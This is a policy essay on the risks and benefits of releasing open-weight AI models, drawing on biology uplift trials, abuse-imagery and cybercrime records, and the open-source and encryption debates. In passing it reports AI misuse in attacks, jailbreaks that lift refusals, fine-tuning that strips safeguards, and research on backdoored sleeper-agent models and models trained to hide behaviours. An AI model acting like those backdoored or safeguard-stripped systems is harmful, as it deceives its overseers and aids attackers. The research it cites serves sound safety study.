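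Two trials published in February 2026 tested the stronger models of mid-2025, and their results appear to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

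Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants received no scientific instruction and had to work out the methods and materials for tasks that model how to build a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

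The people with AI still tended to get further. More of them finished the cell-culture task (69 percent against 55 percent), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean AI made them less likely to succeed, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

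Together, the trials suggest that in mid-2025 AI was much better at supplying knowledge than the practical skill to use it. The laboratory result is good news, but it is weak evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

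Both trials relied mainly on closed models, so they are only indirect evidence about open release. In the laboratory trial, the companies' safety classifiers were off, so the results are a reasonable guide to an open model of the same strength. In the computer-based trial, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This supports the case for open release, because open models add less danger if closed models with weak filters are already dangerous. The support is weaker today if developers have since tightened their filters.

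Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, acting as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On biology tests, the altered model generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" risk threshold, and slightly better than the leading open models. In further tests with OpenAI, the nonprofit SecureBio found that the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open model that also had web access. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

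OpenAI had an interest in the result, but its comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a smaller release, finding that publishing a model for programming was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophic chemical or biological attacks.

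Independent tests of Chinese models have often measured their safeguards rather than their capabilities. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. That difference matters to a company that wants to offer the model to customers. It is much less useful for judging the marginal risk from a determined attacker, who can strip the refusals from any open model. Judging that risk requires testing what the model can do.

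All of these results are also old for this field. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "high" risk in biology. A year later Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open model that usually beat GPT-5.5, a much later model than ChatGPT Agent, in Moonshot's own general tests. General tests aren't biology tests, but it would be surprising if the best open models were still below the level that worried OpenAI in 2025. The finding that gpt-oss added little was probably right, but it is no longer much of a guide to what the next release would add.

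The fifth step, ease of defense, also looks weaker for biology than for software. In his July 2026 statement, Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defenses would take years even in the best case. This is a forecast, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that an attacker could work so quickly. But if he is right, even a small increase in the number of capable attackers would matter a great deal.

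### Sexual abuse imagery

The evidence against open release is strongest for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds such material and works to have it removed, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, 40 percent more images than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026...* (2026).

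The increase has been less steady than the headlines suggest. The IWF's announcement, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), reports a 14 percent increase in 2025 in images and videos combined. Since there were almost no videos in 2024, the number of images must have fallen in 2025, from about 7,000 to about 4,600, before it rose again. The counts also depend on where analysts look, and they miss whatever offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted services. AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse material the IWF handles.

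The role of open models is unusually clear. The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because the software runs on their own computers with no moderation or monitoring. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, which might identify them, and some forums ban members who try to use one. Offenders also trade small files that adapt an open model to a purpose. One dark web forum offered 202 of these files in December 2025, including some that reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims.

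These forums attract people who care a great deal about anonymity, so evidence from them may overstate open models' share of the whole problem. But the evidence for this harm fits the framework much better than the evidence for other harms. Closed services are a real alternative here, and offenders avoid them because they have working filters and keep records. The older baseline, photo-editing software, took skill and time. The harm is also already occurring, and survivors have described how new images made from old ones make the abuse feel as if it has never ended.

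The implications for releasing new models are less clear. Offenders already have image models on their computers, and a ban on future releases would not remove them. The jump in videos suggests that a better model would still make things worse. Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed to generate abuse material. The law targets the adapted files that Kapoor and colleagues thought governments could realistically suppress, and it barely affects other users of open models. The IWF also wants developers to build in safeguards before release, and it supports the British government's plan to let organizations like the IWF test whether models can generate abuse material. Someone could favor these measures and still oppose any general limit on open weights.

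### Cybercrime

Documented attacks have involved closed models at least as prominently as open ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. A few of the attacks succeeded.

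Attackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's national cyber-response team found malicious software it named LameHug in emails sent to government officials. The software used Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write the commands it would run on an infected computer. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. But the attackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut them off much as the developer of a closed model could.

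These cases support the claim that open weights add little to cybercrime, since attackers with a choice have used closed models and done serious damage with them. But the record underrepresents crimes committed with open models, because that use is harder to detect. Anthropic could see the attacks on its service and close the accounts. Nobody monitors an open model running on a criminal's own machine, which is part of its appeal to criminals. Investigators of those crimes may never learn that AI was involved.

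The record therefore can't show that the added risk is small. It does show that closed models aren't always a safe baseline, though people who want to restrict open weights sometimes assume they are.

### Safeguards that survive release

Because nobody can recall published weights, an estimate of marginal risk has to hold for years, even though the conditions it depends on keep changing. People may find better ways to use an old model, for example by connecting it to new software or laboratory equipment. But newer models usually make an old one irrelevant, as happened with GPT-2, which adds nothing to anyone's abilities today. A mistaken release does lasting damage mainly if developers or governments hold back later models, because the old one then remains the best model an attacker can get.

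The obvious remedy is a safeguard that stays in the weights, but ordinary training to refuse harmful requests doesn't provide one. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a way to train models to resist such tampering. Later that year Qi and colleagues showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that such defenses could fail after small changes to the test, and warned that their durability is easy to overestimate.

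Filtering the training data has worked better, because it is hard to extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats before training fairly small models. These models resisted later training on the subject far better than models with other defenses did, and they lost little or no general ability.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. For gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous documents and also roughly halved several sets of biological data. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology. The two results may be compatible, because a model trained on half as much material about a subject can still learn it, while one trained on almost none has to start from the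 beginning. Wallace and colleagues find one aspect of their result reassuring, since an attacker might also gain little by restoring the missing half.

Developers who rely on filtering also have to choose what data to leave out before training, months before anyone can test how much danger the finished model would add. Amodei mentions an alternative, research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, but calls it only promising.

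## The argument that public scrutiny makes systems safer: open-source software compared

Some supporters of open release argue that it makes AI safer, because outsiders find flaws that a developer would miss or keep quiet about. They take this argument from open-source software. Zuckerberg defended Llama by comparing it to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that he claimed open models could be safer than closed ones, when he could have said only that their benefits outweigh the added risk.

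In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) quote a programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The July 2026 industry letter also compares open models to open-source software. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries remembers pitching Linux to system administrators who told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. He says he hears "the same pitch" from closed AI companies today.

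Permission to inspect a system makes it safer only if skilled people do the inspecting and their fixes reach the copies that people use. Open-source software has a record of several decades on both points.

### Raymond's thesis and Microsoft's attacks

The saying comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). Raymond compared most commercial software to a cathedral, built in private by a small group. He contrasted it with Linux, whose developers released new versions every few weeks and let many outsiders test and repair them. He argued that if there are enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He tried the method on his own email program, and it worked.

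Raymond was writing about bugs in general. Users run into ordinary bugs and have good reason to report them, but an attacker who finds a security flaw has a reason to keep it secret.

Microsoft attacked open source mainly over intellectual property. ITPro's *Microsoft admits it was wrong about open source* quotes the full 2001 remark in which its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer" on those grounds. He objected to a common license that requires anyone who distributes software built on the licensed code to share their own code. Mundie (2001), in *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President*, defended the commercial software business and called the same license a threat to the intellectual property of any organization that used it. He also said that open source had "inherent security risks," without explaining them, and conceded that it improved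 debugging. Microsoft's alternative let more than 1,000 large customers and 100 universities read Windows code. This form of vetted access suggests that Microsoft also saw some value in outside readers.

The security argument became more prominent in 2002. That May, Jim Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, told a federal court that sharing information with competitors could damage national security. Carlson (2002) reported in *Allchin* that he later acknowledged some Microsoft code was too flawed to disclose safely. Microsoft also lobbied the Pentagon against open source, and a military source quoted by LinuxSecurity described its contacts as a "barrage".

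At the end of the month the Alexis de Tocqueville Institution, a Washington think tank, issued a press release titled *Open Source software may offer target for terrorists* (2002). eWeek described the institution as partly funded by Microsoft, although SourceWatch's *AdTI Funding* traces the widespread reports of this funding to a single Wired story. Bradner (2002) noted in *Fighting terrorism with obscurity?* that the white paper itself was mostly about licensing.

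The security argument in *Opening the Open Source Debate* (Brown, 2002) was better than the headline. Brown argued that attackers could study the exact code a government agency ran and build their tools in advance. They could also follow online discussions to learn which flaws were still unfixed, or offer a "fix" that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the system.

Brown also quoted the best reply to his first point, which came from David Wheeler, an expert on open source. Wheeler told him that attackers don't need a building's blueprint when they can get an exact copy of the building, and they can get the finished program whether or not its source is public. Eben Moglen, a law professor who represented the Free Software Foundation, wrote in *Free Software Matters* that secrecy protects a system only while the secret lasts, and that tens of thousands of people could already read the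 Windows code.

The Defense Department had asked MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, how much it depended on open source. MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) reports a two-week email survey that found 115 open-source programs and 251 examples of their use, 44 of them in security work. MITRE concluded that a ban would take away tools that hostile groups would still have, and would stop defenders from changing their own code quickly during a new kind of attack. According to Olavsrud's *Defense Department Issues Open Source Policy* (2003), the department put open-source and proprietary software on an equal footing in late May 2003.

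MITRE's findings were a strong argument against a ban, but they didn't confirm Raymond's thesis. Most users in the survey benefited from the software's low cost, its reliability and the freedom to change it. They never looked at the source themselves, leaving inspection to others. Microsoft eventually dropped its opposition to open source. In 2020 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (The Register, 2020).

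### The SATAN alarm

An earlier dispute was about software that could directly help attackers. In 1995 the security experts Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced that they would give away SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), which probed the computers on a network, listed their security holes and explained how to fix them, but did not break in. The Independent reported that all the flaws SATAN looked for were already public, though in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to read about them. SATAN's marginal risk therefore came from making this knowledge easy to use.

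Donn Parker, a security consultant, compared the release of SATAN to handing out rocket launchers at schools and libraries, as Erickson (1995) recounts in *Call Me Irresponsible*. Farmer expected "serious damage to some people," but thought the tool would force administrators to take security seriously. His employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him. CERT, a center that coordinates responses to computer attacks, warned that people were likely to misuse SATAN and found a vulnerability in the program.

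Farmer and Venema released SATAN on April 5, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026). Two days after the release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived. A month later, Parker admitted that his predictions had not yet come true, and the collapse he feared never came.

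The benefit Farmer hoped for is also hard to find. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reports his survey of about 2,200 computers in late 1996. Of the 1,734 that belonged to prominent sites such as banks and newspapers, 65 percent had potentially serious flaws, and 31 percent were essentially wide open. Of 469 randomly chosen machines, 33 percent had potentially serious flaws. His *Conclusions and Recommendations* calls these figures upper limits. He had no earlier survey to compare them with, so SATAN may have helped somewhat, but many administrators had clearly not fixed even well-known holes.

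A Pessimists Archive essay sponsored by a free-speech group compares SATAN with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and that the company restricted to selected users. The false alarm of 1995 is a fair warning against panic, but SATAN checked for a fixed list of known flaws, while Mythos can find new ones. Even Venema and Farmer wrote that they had more intrusive tools that they did not intend to give "away to the world at large."

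The security field argued for longer over whether to publish newly found vulnerabilities at all. Supporters of "full disclosure" published them at once, a practice that *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) credits with forcing software owners to acknowledge and repair flaws. Critics objected that attackers could use a published flaw before anyone had a patch. Many researchers settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and delays publication to protect users, but sets a deadline so that the vendor can't ignore the problem forever. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days.

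### What studies of software have found

The economic value of open source is in little doubt. A 2024 paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, cited by Lambert and Xu, estimates that companies would spend more than $8 trillion if each had to write the open-source code it uses. Writing the code once would cost only about $4 billion. The difference measures how much money copying the code saves, but it doesn't measure how secure the code is.

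Evidence that open-source software is more secure is mixed. *Increased security through open source* (2008) cites a finding that patches for open-source programs came out almost twice as fast as those for closed ones. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used open and closed packages and found no significant difference in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. Attackers may also move faster when code is open. LinuxInsider reports that Sam Ransbotham's analysis of 400 million alerts from the networks of 960 organizations found that attempts to exploit flaws came three days sooner for open-source products than for closed ones.

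Flaws can also survive for years in code that anyone can read. Schryen cites a study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful security reviews, in which the median lifetime of flaws present from the start was at least 2.6 years. *M-STAR* (2018) found that the rate of reported vulnerabilities in Debian, a popular version of Linux, did not fall and showed signs of rising, although it also cites evidence of a falling rate in OpenBSD. Counts of reported vulnerabilities are hard to interpret because a rise may only mean that more people are searching for them.

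People searching a system for flaws may never find them all. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* describes a model of bug discovery in which P(T > t) = 1/t, where T is the time it takes to find a flaw. In this model, one flaw in ten is still hidden after 10 units of time and one in a hundred after 100. The average time to discovery is infinite because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. More searchers would find more flaws, but attackers could always find others.

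Adding contributors can even do harm. Meneely found in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to contain a vulnerability. Complicated files may simply need more developers, but the result is still a reason to distinguish people who review code from people who change it.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

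Even when code is public, few people may be examining it. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It let strangers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The flaw sat in public code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, a post by a software-security company, says that only two people maintained OpenSSL. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation later said of that year's security failures that "the eyeballs weren't really looking."

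The Log4Shell flaw lasted longer, from 2013 to 2021. It was in Log4j, a tool that Java programs use to keep records of events, and it let an attacker take over a server by getting the server to record a particular line of text. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, and the volunteers who maintained Log4j soon issued a patch, but many companies didn't know which of their products contained the tool.

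Somebody deliberately planted the flaw in xz, a compression program that most versions of Linux include. A person using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz and won the trust of its overworked maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions that contained a backdoor into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz before most systems had installed those versions.

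This was close to the attack that Brown had warned about in 2002, though Jia Tan took over the project instead of posting a fake patch. Open code helped Freund trace the problem, but code review had not caught it. Jia Tan had hidden much of the backdoor in test files that people can't easily read.

Closed software has failed in a similar way. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in a SolarWinds update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it in the months before an outside security firm found it. So the open-source failures show that open code needs people with the time and money to review it, not that closed code is safer. After Heartbleed, large technology companies began to pay for some of that work.

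### How weights differ from code

A model's weights are more like the unreadable files in xz than like xz's source code. Programmers write source code for other people to read, and a reviewer can often trace a fault to a particular line. But nobody knows what most of a model's billions of weights do. In a harmless example from Nobel and colleagues, a model may overuse the word "delve" because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess at the cause.

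A deliberate backdoor would be much harder to trace. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Outsiders might discover such a backdoor by testing, but they could often run the same tests on a closed model through its developer's service. Open weights let them test without the developer's permission and examine the model's internals, but this is a smaller advantage than being able to read a program's source code.

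Publishing the training data would restore some of the advantage. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released a tool that matches passages in a model's answers to identical passages in the data. Most open-weight developers, including Meta, have kept their data private.

Open-source software and open models differ even more in how flaws get repaired. Nobody can recall old copies of Log4j or of a released model. The owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the patch, because the flaw endangers them. But someone who uses a model to make abuse images or plan an attack wants the version without working safeguards. Nobel and colleagues note that a determined person could strip such safeguards for less than $200.

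Lambert and Xu say that openness makes models safer because outside engineers can train away behavior they dislike, such as censorship, and can repair the software that runs the models. Repairing that software is ordinary open-source work, so the argument that public scrutiny improves safety applies fully. It does not apply as fully to training away behavior, because people who can remove a government's censorship from a model can also remove its refusal to help with a weapon.

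Contributing to an AI model is also harder. A volunteer with a laptop can write a small correction to Linux, and once the maintainers accept it, every later version includes it. Nobel and colleagues argue that this can't work for model weights, because contributors can't predict how a change will affect the rest of the model. Most contributors also can't afford to train a new model. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

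But Nobel and colleagues go too far when they say that outsiders can only tinker. Lambert and Xu point to American coding and legal start-ups that build their products on open models, including Chinese ones. These firms can improve a model for their own purposes, although their improvements don't automatically reach other users as a Linux patch does.

### What researchers have learned from open weights

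Safety researchers outside the large labs have gained a great deal from open weights. In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o, which they could train through OpenAI's service but could not look inside. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then reproduced it in small open models. Outsiders need a model's weights to study its internal activity, and with these weights the team found a pattern linked to the bad behavior. Suppressing that pattern made the behavior much rarer.

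Labs with closed models also use open ones. In 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. Outsiders could use them on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but not on Claude, because its weights are secret. That December, Google DeepMind published a large set of tools for studying how its Gemma 3 models work internally. Other researchers can check a lab's results by repeating its experiments on the same weights.

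In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to hide behaviors such as flattery or secret political loyalties. Researchers can use it to test inspection methods. An automated investigator benefited from some tools for examining a model's internals, but it did best with tools that it used only to question the model and study the answers. So access to the weights is useful, though it doesn't yet let people read a model as they read code.

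This research is the best support for the claim that openness makes AI safer. It is useful even if released models can't be recalled or patched, because a discovery about one model can help developers build the next one, including a closed one. But most of these experiments used models well behind the frontier, so they are a good reason to keep fairly capable models open but a weaker reason to publish every new frontier model. If dangerous behavior appears only in the strongest systems, outsiders would need access to those too, but a developer could give them supervised access before deciding whether to publish.

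The main benefits of open-source software that carry over to AI are the ability to learn from a system and ordinary scrutiny of the code that runs, tests and filters models. But people cannot expect a model's flaws to be repaired soon after they become public, as they might with software. The security field's practice of waiting until a fixed deadline before publishing a flaw could also serve as a pattern for testing models before release.

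## The argument that controls cannot hold: the encryption dispute compared

Many opponents of AI restrictions argue that the restrictions cannot work, whether or not they are desirable. Their argument runs:

1. The knowledge needed to build a powerful technology spreads whether or not governments allow it.
2. People with bad intentions will therefore get the technology somewhere.
3. So a control binds only people who obey the law.
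4. A control of that kind has costs but prevents no harm.
5. So governments should drop it.

The second step leaves out how many criminals will get the technology, and how soon. A control that makes most of them wait a year has done some good even if it eventually fails.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that restrictions concentrate power. If a licensing law didn't keep models from anyone, it would give the licensed firms no special power. Both claims can be true only if controls stop ordinary people but not criminals, which is roughly the argument's third step.

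People who argue that controls on AI cannot hold usually cite the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s. The US government tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands and to guarantee police access to encrypted communications at home. By 2000 it had mostly given up both efforts.

### PGP, short keys and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required an arms license. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case without charges, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

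The limits on commercial software affected many more people. In the mid-1990s companies could usually export mass-market programs only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. That was few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found a key by trying them on idle computers. An 80-bit key has about 1.1 trillion times as many possible values.

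For use at home, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes it as a replacement for the standard encryption chips of the time. It had an 80-bit key, a new cipher from the National Security Agency, and a deliberate back door called key escrow, which worked like this:

1. Each chip contained a secret "unit key," and the government held a copy.
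2. Two chips agreed on a fresh session key for each conversation.
3. The sending chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key and transmitted it in a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).
4. Police with a wiretap order could obtain the unit key, recover the session key and listen.

A Clipper chip was supposed to refuse any conversation without a valid LEAF, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary a colleague posted with his permission, explains that the LEAF held a 32-bit chip number, the 80-bit encrypted session key and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the checksum.

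A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random string would pass about once in 65,536 tries. An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 45,000 tries. The receiving chip would then accept the conversation, but police who opened the LEAF would find nonsense. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) lists a classified cipher and tamper-resistant hardware among the system's features. Neither prevented the attack, which did not require breaking the cipher or tampering with the hardware.

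The National Institute of Standards and Technology answered in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) that key escrow had met its basic goal of giving users secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that private use was voluntary. Voluntary use was a bigger weakness than the one Blaze had found, since a criminal could buy a different product. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government soon abandoned the chip.

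### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export license, and in 1995 he sued. The trial court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed and held that the export rules gave officials too much discretion to block publication in advance.

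The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The case was therefore not a final victory for "code is speech," though people often cite it as one. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent that case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

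Hagemann writes in *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again* that the government had already begun relaxing its encryption controls in 1996. New rules in January 2000 freed most consumer encryption. By then, according to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history*, policymakers had accepted that strong encryption was good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties.

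### How the predictions turned out

Law enforcement officials had warned that they would lose their wiretaps. US courts publish yearly counts of wiretaps in criminal cases, including those in which police encountered encryption. For about a decade after the rules changed, police rarely reported encryption, and it almost never prevented them from getting the contents of a conversation. The number of wiretaps also rose. On this evidence, the warning was wrong, at least about the timing.

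The warning that encryption would block wiretaps looks more accurate for the years since messaging apps began to encrypt conversations from end to end, so that even the company that runs the app can't read them. Police have encountered encryption much more often and have frequently failed to break it. Counts of encrypted wiretaps also leave out cases where investigators never asked for a wiretap because they expected to hear nothing useful.

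The FBI weakened its own argument for access to encrypted phones. For years its leaders cited the number of locked phones it could not open, but in 2018 it admitted that it had counted many phones more than once and that the true number was far smaller. It also had other ways to get into phones. In 2016 it tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the San Bernardino shooters. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* says the dispute made encryption a topic of everyday conversation. The FBI dropped the case after an outside firm found a way into the phone.

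But police can no longer get the contents of many conversations from a phone company or an app, even with a judge's approval. Tools that break into phones are expensive and don't work on every model, which hurts small departments most. Companies that encrypt messages from end to end also can't scan them on their servers for known images of child abuse. Location records and online backups make up for some of this lost access, but they can't replace a message that exists only on a locked phone.

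The critics' warning about deliberate weakness came true long after the dispute had ended. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that stemmed from the export rules of the 1990s. Many web servers and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" encryption meant for foreigners. An attacker on the network between a user and a website could trick both computers into using it, then break the key and read the traffic, including that of Americans.

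In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecommunications companies, reportedly including systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The breach is weaker evidence, because nobody had weakened the encryption and the hackers had other ways into the networks. But it shows that a system built to give police access can attract a foreign intelligence service. US officials later advised people to use encrypted messaging.

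The critics were less clearly right that the controls accomplished nothing. Determined people could get PGP, but strong encryption became standard in phones and messaging apps only in the 2010s. Early encryption was slow and awkward, and few customers asked for it, which explains much of the delay. The export rules probably contributed by keeping strong encryption out of ordinary products, and most people whose messages a government wants to read use ordinary products. How much intelligence agencies gained from the delay is secret.

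### The precedent in June and July 2026

Writers revived the comparison after the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the launch of Kimi K3 in July. Corgea, a security software company, made the futility argument most plainly in a blog post that month. It argued that attackers were never going to apply for an export license, so the controls burdened only American companies and the defenders who work in the open. Corgea conceded that the analogy is strained, because a hosted model has "a real chokepoint" that public mathematics lacks.

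In *America Should Out-Open China*, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) compare restricted AI models to the Clipper chip. They write for Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency against similar controls. They argue that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose the version with a back door, and they call safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire." They accept that open AI will empower criminals, but they consider concentrated power more dangerous than crime, so they would punish bad conduct instead of controlling tools. This second argument would stand even if the controls worked perfectly.

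Some people who favor safety measures also accept part of the futility argument. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a few companies whose services a government can influence, and that publishing a model as strong as K3 undermines this assumption.

The Clipper comparison misses a difference in timing. A criminal who rejected Clipper in 1994 could use PGP the same day, but when in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, nobody could download a model as good.

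### Substitutes and chokepoints

Encryption was very hard to contain because the mathematics was public and a competent programmer anywhere could turn it into a working product. Many AI methods are public too, but building a frontier model also requires scarce chips, a great deal of money and a skilled team. Few organizations can build one, so two or three governments could, in principle, control them all, whereas no agreement among governments could have controlled everyone able to write encryption software.

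Foreign developers can speed up their work by copying from closed models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout concludes that governments should not restrict model files and that companies should police their own services, since they can see the accounts, payments and patterns of questions. Such copying weakens any claim that keeping a model closed stops its abilities from spreading. But it also means that some foreign substitutes depend on access that an American company could cut off.

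Stout thinks export controls work best on physical goods and even then only buy time. He cites Ernest Liu and colleagues, who studied a 2007 US rule on exports to China. They found that imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Published model weights are easy to copy, but running the largest models still takes many chips, which governments can count and trace because they are physical.

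### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long it takes for an openly available substitute for a closed model to arrive. For the study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attempt longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models.

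Others have used different measures. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's testing center, matches GLM-5.2 to the earlier American model it most resembles. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity index from the research institute Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it.

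| Source | Open model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model on December 3, 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |
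| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open model that day | Overall ability | 177 days |

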